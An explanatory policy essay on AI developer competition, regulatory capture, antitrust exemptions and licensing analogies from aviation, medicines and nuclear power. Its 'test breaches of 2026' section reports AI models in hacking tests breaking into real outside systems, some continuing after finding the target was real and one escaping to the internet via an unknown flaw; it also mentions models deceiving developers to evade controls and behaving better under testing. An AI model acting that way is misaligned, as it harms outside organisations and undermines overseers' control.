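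In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, who worked at EleutherAI, argues that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in ability that put one or a handful of AIs far ahead. When each system is only slightly stronger than the last, people can use older, well-tested AIs to help align the new one. On that reasoning, a group of closely matched developers is safer than one developer far ahead of the rest.

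Belrose also warns that a pause could cause the jump she fears. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. If that continued through a ten-year pause, developers would return to chips that offered sixteen times as much computing power per dollar, and they could use the whole improvement at once. Her warning is much weaker against Bostrom's six-month pause, during which chips would improve by about 15% at that rate.

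Some advocates also hope to use AIs to supervise other AIs. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that the right checks and balances might protect people even if no single system were safe on its own. One company could attempt this with several of its own models. Bostrom thought a single owner could balance its models' abilities better than rival companies could, but that the models would be more alike and so more likely to share a fault.

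Publishing code doesn't necessarily solve that problem, because developers who build on the same code will also produce similar systems. Distillation could have the same effect, since a model trained on another's answers may pick up some of the other's faults.

### Five developers

An example shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose five developers each have a 30% chance of building a misaligned system powerful enough to cause a disaster. With only one of them, the risk would be 30%.

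If the five fail independently and one bad system is enough for a disaster, the formula for misuse applies again, with developers in place of attackers, and the risk is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If the good systems can contain the bad ones unless the bad ones are a majority, the risk is the chance that three, four or five developers fail:

10 × 0.3^3 × 0.7^2 + 5 × 0.3^4 × 0.7 + 0.3^5 ≈ 16%

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four developers, respectively, out of five. If all five share the same flaw, so that either all fail or none does, the risk is 30%, the same as with one developer. The table also shows the results for other chances of failure.

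| Case | 20% chance each | 30% chance each | 40% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Five, independent, one bad system is enough | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| Five, independent, disaster needs a majority | 6% | 16% | 32% |
| Five, all failing together | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Competition could raise each developer's chance of failure, moving them to the right-hand column, and outside criticism could lower it, moving them to the left. If racing raised the chance from 30% to 40%, five developers would be slightly more dangerous than one unhurried developer, even when good systems can contain a minority of bad ones. If outside criticism cut the chance to 20%, the risk from five developers would fall to 6% under the same assumption. But if good systems can't contain even one bad one, criticism would have to cut each developer's chance to about 7% to make five developers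 as safe as one at 30%.

In practice, good AI systems would probably contain bad ones only some of the time. Suppose five developers each have an independent 30% chance of building a bad system. If three or more bad systems always cause a disaster, but good systems can sometimes contain one or two, then five developers are safer than one only if containment works more than about 80% of the time.

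Correlation doesn't change that figure, but it moves the risk towards 30% from either direction. If there is an even chance that all five succeed or fail together, the 83% falls to 57% and the 16% rises to 23%. The critics' case for diversity therefore depends on containment. Without it, five different systems are more dangerous than five copies of the same one, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is higher.

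Counting AI systems also ignores differences in their power. *The Polarity Problem* assumes that the first power-seeking AI will probably prevail if it gains power quickly relative to the time before the second arrives. A four-month lead would matter far more if an AI could seize power in a few weeks than if it needed years. The other systems also might not side with humanity. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

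This arithmetic is a weak argument for limiting the number of developers. If one misaligned system is enough to cause disaster, going from five developers to eight raises the risk from 83% to 94%, but keeping newcomers out would still leave it at 83%. A rule that reduced every developer's chance of failure would achieve much more, and it would have to cover the leading companies first.

### The test breaches of 2026

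One case suggests that competing developers can fail in the same way. Irregular builds simulated networks where developers test their models' hacking skills. A configuration error left some of these networks connected to the real internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into outside systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular describes the breaches as a single issue. Irregular told the four companies in late July, but they disclosed their breaches separately, with Google last. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed its breach on a mistake by its testing partner.

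Four rival companies had the same kind of accident because they relied on the same supplier, so they were not four independent safeguards. This gives some support to the advocates' doubts about diversity, but the shared fault was in the test networks, and it doesn't show that the models had similar misaligned goals. The developers were testing how well the models could hack, and *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, says the models generally treated the real computers as part of the exercise.

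Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had compromised real organisations. That is a tiny fraction, but Anthropic did the review itself. In four of the six, the model came across evidence that its target was real and carried on, which is harder to blame on the supplier. Irregular has not published a total for all its customers, and one computer scientist accused it of wording its report so that several compromises sounded like one.

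OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a separate case. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, whereas the models from Anthropic and Meta had access because of an error by Irregular. The OpenAI case is closer to the kind of failure that the calculation describes, because one developer's system reached the internet on its own.

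The aftermath also gives the critics some support. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to search its own records for similar problems. Hugging Face used another developer's open-weight model in its own investigation. These responses show that different systems can help people investigate a failure after it happens. Containing a more capable system that tries to hide what it is doing would be much harder.

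### Harm without a single bad system

The calculation also assumes that disaster comes from at least one system that pursues goals nobody intended. In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, create, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, institutions could slowly lose their reasons to look after human interests, even if every system does what its owner asks.

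Competition could make this worse. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to a cheaper rival that lets AI make them, and a government may fear falling behind another country that does the same. In the five-developer example, people could lose control even if all five succeeded. But giving one company control of all AI wouldn't prevent this either, since its owners would need everyone else even less.

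*All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory by a researcher who works on AI safety, rejects the idea that markets must push people to hand over control to AI. The researcher wants no single entity, including the AI itself, to be in charge, and argues that economies run on what humans value and that people and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency to keep their autonomy. This answers the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but that choice may not last if one country or company can undercut it.

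Bostrom saw a similar difficulty in 2017 when he imagined many AIs competing for human customers, none of them strong enough to take over. He doubted this balance would last without a state powerful enough to regulate the AIs and enforce the law. Critics who rely on competition to keep AI in check may therefore need a stronger government than many of them want.

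## Does regulation check powerful AI companies or entrench them?

Five companies lead American AI, and they can mostly train and release models without anyone's permission. Advocates argue that rules would make these companies accountable. Critics reply that the companies help write the rules and gain power as a result. So far there is little evidence for either view, because the first American laws are too weak to do much to restrain companies or keep out their rivals.

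### Amodei's answer to Baker

On 15 August 2026 Amodei answered Baker's claim that regulation concentrates power. He thinks the outcome depends on what a rule contains. He also doesn't quite accept the opposite view, which he said is common outside Silicon Valley, that regulation restrains corporations and helps ordinary people. He called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one, because fair institutions can themselves spread power and, at their best, "vest power in ideas rather than people". He argued that courts may seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

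The comparison with courts is more useful for testing a proposed regulator than for defending it. A court can restrain the powerful because the parties don't choose or pay the judge, the judge gives reasons in public, and the loser can appeal. In the same post Amodei endorsed Hassabis's idea of a body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version would have money and expert staff, but the companies it judged would pay for it, so it would be less independent than a court.

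Amodei also said that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Besides the exemptions for companies with low revenue, he mentioned stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones and a plan to slow only the best models while others catch up. He thinks this would hurt the leaders' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers.

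Frazier (2026) writes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants legislators to look at what small firms experience. He gives no figures, and it's hard to see how a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would directly burden a firm that trains nothing near that size. A start-up might still be burdened indirectly if its large customers demanded the same paperwork from it.

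Whether a slowdown would hurt the leaders depends on how quickly challengers arrive. In the hypothetical market used earlier, five firms share a yearly margin of $110 billion and each spends $20 billion on chips, staff and experiments, leaving each a profit of $2 billion. If all five slow down and cut that spending to $15 billion, each makes $7 billion. But the market now has room for seven firms, and if two challengers enter, each firm's profit falls to about $700 million. Amodei's claim requires challengers to enter. The leaders would keep their higher profits as long as something kept challengers out. Anthropic also wants the government to keep advanced chips from China and crack down on distillation, and those policies would keep some challengers out.

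### Who learns more, and who can act on it?

Anyone can read a published safety plan, including journalists, investors and rivals, and SB 53 legally requires the company to follow it. But only California's Attorney General can sue over a breach, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The company can also rewrite its plan, provided it reports major changes within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group's paper, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), quotes Newsom as saying the law he signed "does a little, not enough".

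Companies send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public-records law, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The public will get an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Some secrecy makes sense, since a report might describe an unfixed security flaw, but it leaves the public dependent on officials to notice a pattern and act on it.

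The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it might have depended on whether its agents had deceived the company.

Whistleblower protection gives power to employees, who can sue without waiting for the Attorney General. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, says that once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. Courts may also make the company pay the employee's legal fees. But late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion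 of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who notices a problem outside her own job may not be covered.

How well an outside audit checks a company depends heavily on who grants the auditor access. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei proposed in September that evaluators from groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, should have continuous access to companies' systems, much as employees do. METR would learn far more from that access than from a published plan. But if the access rests on the company's consent, the company can end it after an unwelcome finding, and the evaluator can respond only by going public. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations without the company's consent.

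Penalties differ even more. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), citing Bloomberg, put Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at more than $11.5 billion. At that rate, the company took in $1 million, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, about every eleven minutes. Under the EU AI Act, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a large company, 3% is about eleven days' revenue. A company about to list its shares could lose much more from a lawsuit than from the Californian fine, because it would have to explain the case to investors.

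### Enforcement so far

There is little public evidence yet about how California enforces its law. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), still described the state as making its first decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their plans should be and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues value the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later rules, and they want California to strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government hears about serious incidents.

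One of that report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. These moves don't show that the report was biased, but they do show how easily people move between the companies, the regulator and the institutes that advise on both, which is a common route to regulatory capture.

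Europe has moved faster. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.) In one set, the Office asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

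The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks about compliance. This may help the critics, because a company with staff in Brussels can settle its problems in conversation, while a smaller one is more likely to receive a formal letter. However, nobody outside the Commission knows how large these companies were.

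After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But requests for information are only a preliminary step, and Mätzler was still drawing lessons from the first ones on 2 December.

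Some small firms worried that Brussels was doing too little. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complaining that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with silence. The campaign group SaferAI wanted the EU's AI Office to use its powers early and concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. But the largest American companies have Trump's protection. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, he accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences.

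### Rules the companies can afford

A company gains most easily from a rule that requires something it already does. Anthropic had voluntarily published a safety plan for years before California's SB 53 required one, so the law changed little for the company.

The timing of the companies' warnings has also made people suspicious. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" that American leaders wanted a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, said that OpenAI and Anthropic lack large, lasting advantages over competitors and warned against letting them form a "safety cartel". Both accept that the companies' fears about safety are genuine.

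Von Thun prefers the EU's approach, in which legislators set the duties, and says people should worry about letting the companies decide what is safe. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both critics would answer capture with a stronger regulator, which is the opposite of what Sacks wants.

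Trump's objection is also hard to reconcile with the theory of regulatory capture. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules might ruin Anthropic or protect it from competition, but they are unlikely to do both.

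### Permission to slow down together

The objection is most serious when companies ask to be allowed to cooperate. A frontier developer that slows down alone loses ground, so it wants its rivals to slow down too. But Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

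The main proposal is a bill that Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced in July. Its first part would let companies share information and help each other against listed AI security risks, such as theft by foreign rivals, weapons development and loss of control. Its second part would let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks.

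The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. But in the text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that prohibition applies only to the first part. Before slowing down together, companies would have to send the Justice Department a notice describing the risk and the restriction. Their agreement would need neither the department's approval nor an end date. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so a start-up harmed by the agreement might never learn that it existed.

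The bill has limits. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose played no more than an insubstantial part, so an agreement to fix prices should fail that test. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. But the listed risks include foreign rivals copying a model by distillation in a way that threatens national security. Companies could therefore agree to hold back a model because a Chinese developer might copy it, and the same agreement would protect their sales from a cheaper version. A court would find it very hard to separate the two purposes.

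Officials from both parties doubt that companies need the exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Joe Biden, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Guidance from 2014 already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, reply that uncertainty about the law can still deter legitimate work. (Schnabel's Law Reform Institute also backs the bill.)

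The old guidance doesn't clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. So companies most need the part of the bill that covers these agreements, which is also the part most likely to help a cartel. Congress could pass only the first part, or it could require official approval, an expiry date and public notice for the second. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that, in exchange for the exemption, companies regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent tests. That would partly answer Konwinski's complaint about access.

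Congress could also set the pace itself. Companies that obey the same law don't have to make an agreement with each other, so they would need no exemption. The power to decide would then go to officials, who are at least subject to courts and elections.

### Motives and effects

Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, campaign groups with no AI models to sell, joined Google in backing the Banks–Schiff bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode argued that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats once they could legally cooperate. His motive is easier to trust than Google's, but if the bill let the leading companies divide up the market, his intentions wouldn't prevent it. Likewise, Anthropic's wish to beat OpenAI doesn't make a safety test useless.

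A company's response to a rule can still hint at the rule's effect, because the company knows its own costs better than legislators do. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and raised concerns about SB 53. Wiener welcomed the opposition as a sign that the legislation was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53. If the industry had expected strict rules to protect it from competitors, it would have had little reason to fight outside audits and larger fines. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it supported SB 53 and the audits in Illinois.

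This looks like a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes, because lighter rules do less to shut out newcomers.

By September 2026 the positions had shifted. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named third-party audits among the measures that both the large developers and safety advocates supported (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The summer's incidents may have changed the companies' minds. The companies may also object less to audits when they can choose the auditor, as they can under the FRONTIER Act.

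## What do aviation, medicines and nuclear power show about licensing?

A government agency has to approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, a new medicine before a company sells it, and a new reactor before a utility runs it. Advocates of licensing cite these industries as proof that prior permission is normal. The 2023 white paper on frontier regulation called such requirements common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, in a passage that AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* reproduces. In the June 2026 essay that proposed compulsory testing, Amodei compared frontier models to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and suggested the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model. (Cars don't fit very well. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own designs against federal standards, and no agency approves a car before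 it goes on sale.)

Regulators license products in all three industries, but the industries have turned out very differently. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, hundreds of companies develop drugs, and American utilities have hardly built any reactors for decades.

### Aircraft

The FAA approves an airliner in stages. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers each aircraft. The manufacturer can make test flights before it has these certificates, but it can't deliver aircraft to airlines. According to the FAA, certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years. Much of that time overlaps with design work and test flights that Boeing or Airbus would do anyway, so it's hard to say how much time approval adds.

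Flying has become much safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Certification deserves some of the credit, but so do better engines, navigation and pilot training. Investigators also helped by publishing the causes of crashes so that every manufacturer could learn from them.

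The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. For decades it appointed individual engineers at Boeing to check designs on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these people. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had around 45 staff.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. During flight tests, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the horizontal tail in one go from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and some of the FAA officials assessing the aircraft didn't learn of the change. In March 2017 the FAA approved the MAX as a variant of a design it had first certified in 1967. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software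 on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Investigators for a House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld information about the 737 MAX and that the FAA had supervised the company badly. Congress then gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees act on the agency's behalf. China and the European Union had grounded the MAX before the FAA did, so foreign regulators provided a check on the FAA. A single global licensing body for AI would remove that check.

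AI regulators would probably also have to delegate, since few experts on frontier models work for governments. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work for separate organisations, an improvement on Boeing's arrangement, but developers would still choose them. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on their own standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The MAX case also suggests that testers need to see late changes, which are routine in AI.

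Licensing doesn't explain very well why so few companies make airliners. Federal certification began in the 1920s, when many small firms built aeroplanes, and four American companies (Boeing, Douglas, Lockheed and Convair) were still building large airliners around 1960. Convair and Lockheed left the market after losing money on models that sold poorly, and Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Airbus entered in the 1970s under similar rules, with government funding.

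The case of China's COMAC is better evidence for the critics. Chinese regulators certified its C919 airliner in 2022, but in 2025 Europe's aviation regulator expected to need another three to six years to approve it. Whether or not that review is justified, it keeps a competitor to Airbus and Boeing out of Europe while it lasts.

### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets involved earlier in a product's life. A company tests a compound on animals, then needs the agency's consent before giving it to people. Phase I trials check for toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and works in patients, eventually in hundreds or thousands. The company submits the results to the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

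Amodei says this process typically takes seven to eight years. The FDA's review of the final application usually takes only about ten months, or six for a priority drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI* that the main cost of approval is the experiments that come before the agency's decision. A 2020 study in *JAMA* put the median cost of developing a drug at just under $1 billion, including failures and the cost of capital. A Tufts University research centre that receives money from the drug industry had estimated $2.6 billion. Both figures include research that a careful company would do even without an FDA.

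The benefit is easiest to see in the drugs that never went on sale. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide but in very few Americans, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman later found that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after it, and he argued that patients had lost more than they gained. (The decline had already started before 1962.)

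Requiring approval also gives companies a strong reason to obey the rules. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts drug firms, which can't sell without permission, with large technology companies, which can budget for fines. Carpenter and Ezell say that a company that needs approval for its next drug has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Frontier developers release several models a year, so licensing would put the same pressure on them. This pressure should reassure people who think the companies are too powerful, but a company that depends on officials' goodwill may also be reluctant to criticise them.

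Since 1984, makers of *generics*, copies of drugs whose patents have expired, haven't had to repeat the large trials. Instead, they show that the copy has the same active ingredient and, usually with a study of a few dozen volunteers, that it reaches the bloodstream at nearly the same rate and in nearly the same amount. Generics filled 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 and fill about 90% today.

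In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), regulatory adviser Eric Miller compares Amodei's proposals to letting the inventors of drugs design an approval process so costly that generics never appear. The 1984 law shows that legislators can instead make it easier for generics to be approved. For AI, the equivalent might be a short review for any model no more capable than one already on the market. That review would be harder to run than the one for generics, because a generic contains the same molecule as the original, whereas two AI models with the same test scores can differ in what else they can do.

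### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is the critics' best example. Under the older American procedure, a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it, so it could finish a plant and still be unable to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, after local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. Since 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been able to issue a single licence before construction starts. The utility behind two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, applied for these licences in 2008 and received them in 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion.

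Supporters of nuclear power often blame regulation for the industry's decline. The rules kept changing in the 1970s, so builders had to redo finished work, and regulators added more requirements after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But the industry was in trouble before the accident. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after 1973, interest rates were high, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

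Eash-Gates and colleagues, a team led from MIT, reported in 2020 that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Some of the extra supervision may have been meant to satisfy inspectors, so regulation could still be responsible for part of the soft costs. But South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, kept costs down by building the same few designs repeatedly.

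NuScale's small reactor separates the two explanations better than most cases. The company says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application, and the design received final certification in January 2023. That November, NuScale cancelled its first project because the expected price of the electricity had risen by more than half and too few utilities had signed up. The application cost would keep out most start-ups, but NuScale had already paid it when it cancelled the project.

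Licensing delays can also cause deaths. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces around eight terawatt-hours a year, so if a utility burns coal instead, about 200 more people die each year. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by delaying a model that would have sped up medical research.

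Nuclear power had no free market before licensing to serve as a comparison, because the US government controlled the technology completely until 1954. Four companies, Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, supplied nearly all of America's large reactors in the following decades. Only Westinghouse and a General Electric partnership with Hitachi still sell them, mainly because so few utilities buy them.

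### Does the FDA's method fit frontier AI?

Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist and a leading historian of the FDA. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, supported his work with Ezell. Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. They argue that it works for drugs because everyone can tell what the product is, the companies are well known and can't easily hide a trial or the sale of a new drug, and scientists know most of what can go wrong and how to measure it.

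They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet. Fine-tuning or new software around a model can change its risks, so it isn't clear when a modified model becomes a new product. Regulators might miss many small developers, although they could monitor the data centres that large training runs need. A failed drug does no harm in storage, but someone could steal and use an unreleased model's weights, so a regulator may have to approve development as well as release.

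Their biggest doubts are about enforcement and testing. Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises after approval. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

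The table compares the industries on the points that matter most for AI.

| | Can testers find the main dangers before release? | Does the product change afterwards? | Can others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Mostly, through ground and flight tests | Yes, but major changes need new approval | Only with a large factory and years of work |
| Medicines | Common side effects, yes; rare ones often appear only after sale | The molecule stays the same | Fairly easily, but patents and factory inspections restrain copying |
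| Reactors | Partly, through calculations and tests of components | Slowly, and major changes need approval | No |
| Frontier AI | Partly, for dangers that testers think to look for | Constantly, through updates, fine-tuning and new tools | Yes, almost free for anyone who has the weights |

Testing doesn't provide certainty in these industries either. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of seeing even one case. AI testers can run a model millions of times, which no drug company can do with patients. But users trying to cause harm will look for inputs that testers missed, and Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that a model may behave better when it is being tested.

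The main weakness of the comparison is that AI models can be copied. The FAA can ground the Boeing 737 MAX and the FDA can take a drug off the market, but nobody can recall a model once its weights have been published. That makes a check before release more important, and also gives a cautious regulator more reason to refuse approval.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an "FDA for AI", noting that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government act only after a drug was on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. The early law was weak. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 1916 a man was fined $20 for selling mineral oil as snake oil. California's disclosure law may also be an early step, though Carpenter and Ezell warn that learning from experience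 works poorly if the first disaster is catastrophic.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval and calls for "earnest consideration" of it, but recommends taking several preparatory steps first. It also notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Most do one narrow job, such as helping to read a scan, which makes them much easier to test than a chatbot.

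### Regulated and concentrated industries

Critics sometimes cite Boeing or the nuclear industry as evidence that licensing creates oligopolies. But a regulated industry can be concentrated for other reasons. Airliners and reactors are large, complicated machines, which makes them expensive to develop and dangerous when they fail. The expense drives companies out, and the danger leads governments to regulate. Kahn similarly writes that regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated, though he gives no evidence for this.

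Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an oligopoly, because a regulator can't watch thousands of developers. They admit that nobody has proved this. The idea is uncomfortable for advocates because, if it is right, even an agency that nobody had captured would have a practical reason to prefer an industry of five companies.

The best way to separate these effects is to see what happens when the rules change. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared drug research in the United States and Britain during the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which didn't pass an equivalent of the 1962 law. That suggests the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and that other causes, such as easy discoveries running out, raised it at least as much.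 Other research found that fewer companies introduced new drugs in the years after the law, and that the largest companies accounted for a greater share of them.

Generics grew after 1984 because companies entered the market once legislators cut the cost of the evidence needed for approval. This also shows that approval can keep competitors out when it is expensive compared with what they expect to earn. In the earlier entry model, a $50 million compliance cost drove out only small developers, but an approval process as expensive as drug trials would threaten frontier companies too.

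### Would models have to queue?

Sacks's "DMV for AI" objection is more about delay than money. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a strongly partisan article, quotes him predicting in August 2026 that models would wait in line for tests, which would "slow us down horribly", and saying that the FAA and FDA take years to approve products. Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, which is true but doesn't address the delays.

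Companies spend most of those years designing and testing the product, and tests of AI models take far less time. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Hassabis wants developers to submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. His proposed body would exempt start-ups. But Sacks is right that a queue can form even if each review is short.

Whether a queue forms depends on the number of review teams. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that developers worldwide will release about 23 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and 34 in 2028. If each review takes a team 30 days on average, two teams can do about 24 a year, barely enough for 2027. The table gives the long-run average wait before a review begins, calculated with a standard queueing formula that assumes models arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others.

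| New models a year | Review teams | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 | About 8 months |
| 23 | 3 | 11 days |
| 23 | 4 | 2 days |
| 34 | 4 | 11 days |

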